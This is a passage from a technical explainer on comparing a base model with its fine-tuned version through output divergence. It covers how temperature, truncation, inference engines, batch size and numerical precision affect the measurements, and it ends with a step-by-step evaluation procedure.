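KL is about 460 times larger at temperature 1 than at 0.5. The log-probability ratio is instead larger at 0.5, because dividing the logits by 0.5 doubles every difference between them. Temperature doesn't change how logit differences rank the tokens at a position, so it doesn't affect the lists that Diff Mining produces.

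If the harmful token can appear at any of the 500 positions in a response, the tuned model writes it at least once in 39% of responses at temperature 1, but in only 0.05% at temperature 0.5. The base model's rate at temperature 1 is also 0.05%. A team that tested the base model at temperature 1 and the tuned model at 0.5 would see no change.

A high temperature can magnify rare changes, but it also raises the probability of every other rare token. If the example had 150,000 additional junk tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion, together they would take 82% of the probability at temperature 2. The harmful token would get 0.5% instead of 3.1%, and KL(tuned||base) would fall from 0.076 to 0.014. Most of the sampled text would be gibberish.

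### Truncation

Many services also remove improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a total probability of p, and both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the two-token example at temperature 1, greedy decoding and any top-p setting up to 0.999 remove the harmful token, so every divergence measure is exactly zero.

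Top-k can have the opposite effect. With a full vocabulary and k = 20, the harmful token might rank second in the tuned model and fiftieth in the base model. Truncation then sets its probability to zero only in the base model, which makes KL(tuned||base) infinite, while total variation is still about 0.001. The infinite value correctly flags a harmful change here, but it would also appear if two harmless tokens swapped places across the top-20 cutoff.

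Truncation can also increase a measure that stays finite. In the savings example, keeping only the top two tokens raises total variation from 0.45 to 0.67.

### The full distribution and the deployed one

An evaluator can reasonably measure either the full distribution or the deployed distribution. The full distribution is the model's output distribution at temperature 1 with no tokens removed. The deployed distribution is the one users get after the service applies its temperature, truncation and any system prompt.

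The full distribution suits an audit because a finding about the weights still holds when decoding settings change. Customers can often set their own temperature, anyone who downloads the weights can switch truncation off, and a provider can change its defaults after the audit ends. The deployed distribution is better for a release check, which tests what users will receive under settings that the developer controls.

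Reporting divergence for both the full and the deployed distributions, as *Sparse but Critical* does, is worth the small extra effort. A change that appears only in the full distribution could show up in deployment if the settings change. If a change appears only in the deployed distribution, the likely cause is the settings or the truncation cutoff. A release that lowers the default temperature along with new weights could look safer than its predecessor even if the weights had become worse, and this would be visible only in the full distribution.

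### How sensitive a model is to its settings

In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for the temperatures at which a small change in temperature affects the output most. They had Pythia 70M, a very small open model, continue a sentence by 10 tokens, and drew 20,480 continuations at each temperature. For each point on the temperature scale, they pooled the continuations from the five temperatures just below it, did the same for the five just above, and estimated how well an ideal classifier could tell which group a text came from.

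The result had two peaks, at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Below the first peak, the model nearly always wrote the same text. Between the peaks, its output was varied but sensible, and above the second it became increasingly random. The test used one prompt and a model far smaller than any current assistant, so the peaks may be at different temperatures for other prompts and models. But the method uses the same kinds of measure that evaluators use to compare models, and it detected large changes in output while the weights stayed the same.

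Fine-tuning can alter this sensitivity. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. Alignment training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5, and could reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

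With fewer plausible tokens to choose from, an aligned model should depend less on its decoding settings. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions:

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at temperature 1, no truncation | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, pre-trained | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
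| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

In each pair, the aligned model lost less. Yang and colleagues say that aligned models typically lose under 10%, but the aligned 8B model lost almost 20%, more than the pre-trained 70B model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is insensitive to its settings just because it is aligned.

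The same change of settings therefore affects a pre-trained model and its aligned version differently, which changes the divergence between them. Suppose alignment changes three next-token probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. Total variation is 0.30 at temperature 1, 0.31 at temperature 0.5, 0.17 at temperature 2 and zero under greedy decoding. With top-p at 0.7 it is 0.38, and KL(base||tuned) is infinite because the aligned model keeps only one token while the base model keeps two.

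Stable accuracy is also weak evidence about rare harms. In the two-token example, the harmful token raises the branching factor only from 1.00 to 1.01, but lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes that token a thousand times rarer. The flip rate can't detect this change either, because temperature never changes which token is most likely. Felicio found that the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 1.01 and 1.11 for temperatures from 0.25 to 2.

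### Two inference engines with identical weights

Even at fixed decoding settings, the inference engine that runs the model affects the result. Price and colleagues compared two engines, vLLM and SGLang, running the same Qwen3-0.6B weights and sampling from the 20 most probable tokens at temperature 1. Each engine wrote 512 stories of exactly 500 tokens about a robot learning to paint. The total variation distance between their responses was 0.586, so an ideal guesser shown one story could name the engine 79% of the time.

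A fine-tune that gave the harmful token a probability of 1 in 1,000 at every position would put it into 39% of responses. The total variation would be 0.39, which is smaller than the total variation from changing the engine.

About half of the 0.586 came from truncation. In those responses, at least one token was on one engine's list of 20 but not on the other's, which makes a KL estimate from the same responses infinite. The rest came from small differences in log-probability, typically 0.05 for each chosen token that both engines kept. If the differences at 500 positions are roughly independent, they add up to about 0.05 × √500, or 1.1 nats, so the two engines' probabilities for the whole story differ by a factor of three.

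KL over the full distribution would probably rank the two changes more usefully, because differences of 0.05 add only about 0.0013 nats per token, or 0.65 nats per story, while the harmful token adds 3.0 nats.

The engine comparison was sensitive to nearly everything that Price and colleagues varied:

| Condition | Result at 500 tokens |
|---|---|
| Original measurement | 0.586 |
| Top 5 tokens instead of 20 | 0.86 |
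| Top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| A coding prompt | 0.37 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |

A batch is a group of requests that the hardware processes together. The last two rows isolate the effect of scoring, because the stories still came from the original batches of 512. They don't measure the distance between the engines at the batch sizes in those rows. The effect of scoring is about as large as the effect of the prompt.

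Some of the sensitivity was hard to foresee. When the researchers requested 2,000 tokens instead of 500, SGLang reserved more memory for each response and so ran smaller batches. The distance over the first 500 tokens was 0.541.

The coding prompt gave a lower value, apparently because the model was more confident. The tokens it chose had an average probability of 0.70, against 0.54 for the story, and the engines' results differed less for confident predictions. Larger models might therefore show smaller distances than this 0.6-billion-parameter one, but Price and colleagues did not compare the engines on a larger model.

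### Where the differences come from

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up thousands of numbers for every logit.

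A hosted model can return different log-probabilities for the same input, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes this to changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, may split a sum differently when the batch is larger. The company disputes the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual operations give identical results when repeated on identical inputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also names the graphics card model, driver version and library updates as causes.

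In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what this does to greedy decoding. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between configurations. The test has only 30 problems, so this is fewer than three answers. But response lengths also varied, with a typical standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, both kinds of variation disappeared on this test.

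In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs diverged at a position where the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. The total variation between the two predictions is 0.03, about 30 times the harmful token's, while the KL is about 0.002 nats, a third of the harmful token's. They picked this position because the runs diverged there, so most positions will have less noise.

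Rounding also creates false flips. Felicio notes that bfloat16 logits fall on a grid with a spacing of 0.0625 to 0.25, which left the two leading tokens exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps. For very small changes to a model, ties accounted for most of the flips. Computing the final layer in 32 bits removes these ties.

Serving faults can change a model's outputs systematically as well as add noise. InfoQ (2025) reported on three bugs at Anthropic that degraded responses from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, another corrupted token generation, and the third was a compiler error that affected the selection of the most probable tokens. A user who compared outputs from before and after the bugs appeared could have detected a real change and wrongly attributed it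 to fine-tuning.

### Separating noise from a real difference

The upward bias from noisy probabilities, described earlier, can be large. Suppose every probability has an independent relative error of 0.019, the level Price and colleagues measured for vLLM in batches of 256. Two sets of scores from the same model for the same 500-token response then differ by about 0.6 nats, and the estimated total variation distance between the model and itself is about 0.23. Averaging 16 repeated queries at each position divides the errors by four and lowers the estimate to about 0.06. If two models really differed, the estimate would level off at a positive value as more queries were averaged.

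Price and colleagues compared different kernels for one part of the network. The "auto" setting selects the cuDNN kernel, so the distance between "auto" and cuDNN should be zero. They also compared two kernels that really differ. With single queries, the differences in log-probability had nearly the same spread in both comparisons. With more repetitions, the distance between "auto" and cuDNN kept falling along the noise floor, while the distance between the two differing kernels settled above it.

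Repeated runs help only if they are independent. Reloading the software between passes sometimes produced byte-for-byte identical results, which would make the noise look like zero. Averaging repeated runs also doesn't remove a systematic effect. In batches of 1,024, both engines gave almost the same scores every time, but the result was still 0.423 instead of 0.586. A difference that remains after averaging is real, but the serving software rather than the weights may have caused it.

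The scoring method can introduce this kind of systematic error. Both engines offer a function that scores a finished text in one pass, which is faster than generating it token by token but uses a different computation. SGLang's function gave a probability of zero to 37% of the stories that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues instead replayed each story through the normal generation process, forcing the next token at every step and recording the probabilities before the forcing took effect, and no story then received a probability of zero.

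### A procedure for comparing two models

These results suggest the following steps for an evaluator who can run both models:

1. Run both on the same engine version, type and number of graphics cards, numerical precision, batch size and maximum response length. Use 32-bit arithmetic if the budget allows, at least for the final layer.
2. Use the same prompt template and system prompt. If the release changes either, test the new weights with the old template as well.
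3. Score text through the same computation that generates it.
4. Compare each model with itself, using the same prompts and number of repeats but different companions in each batch. This gives the noise floor, which can differ between the two models if one is more confident.
5. Compare the base model with itself across two batch sizes or types of graphics card, to find out how large a difference the serving conditions can produce alone.
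6. Measure the full distribution at temperature 1, with both directions of KL and the largest log-probability ratios.
7. Measure the deployed distribution with total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stay finite after truncation, and count how often a token is available to only one model.
8. Repeat the measurement over a range of settings, such as temperatures of 0.5, 1 and the highest that users can select, with and without truncation.

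If the distance between the base and tuned models is no larger than the one from step 5, the evaluator can attribute it to fine-tuning only because step 1 held the serving conditions fixed. The evaluator can't rely on this when comparing with figures from someone else's hardware. The report should state all of these conditions, including the response length. Keeping them fixed also helps if someone later has to replay a particular output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tests a way to bring outputs at different precisions closer together, but does not guarantee identical text.

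Testing the range of settings in step 8 takes little extra compute under teacher forcing, because an evaluator who has stored the full logits can apply any temperature or truncation to them without running the models again. Whole-response measures need fresh samples for each setting, because the settings change the text the models produce.

A customer of a commercial service has almost no control over the serving software. The best substitute is to alternate requests to the two models over the same hours, so both run under similar traffic, and to estimate the noise floor from the variation in each model's own replies. The customer should also check whether the service reports log-probabilities from before or after it applies temperature and truncation. If one service reports them from before and the other from after, identical models will appear to differ.
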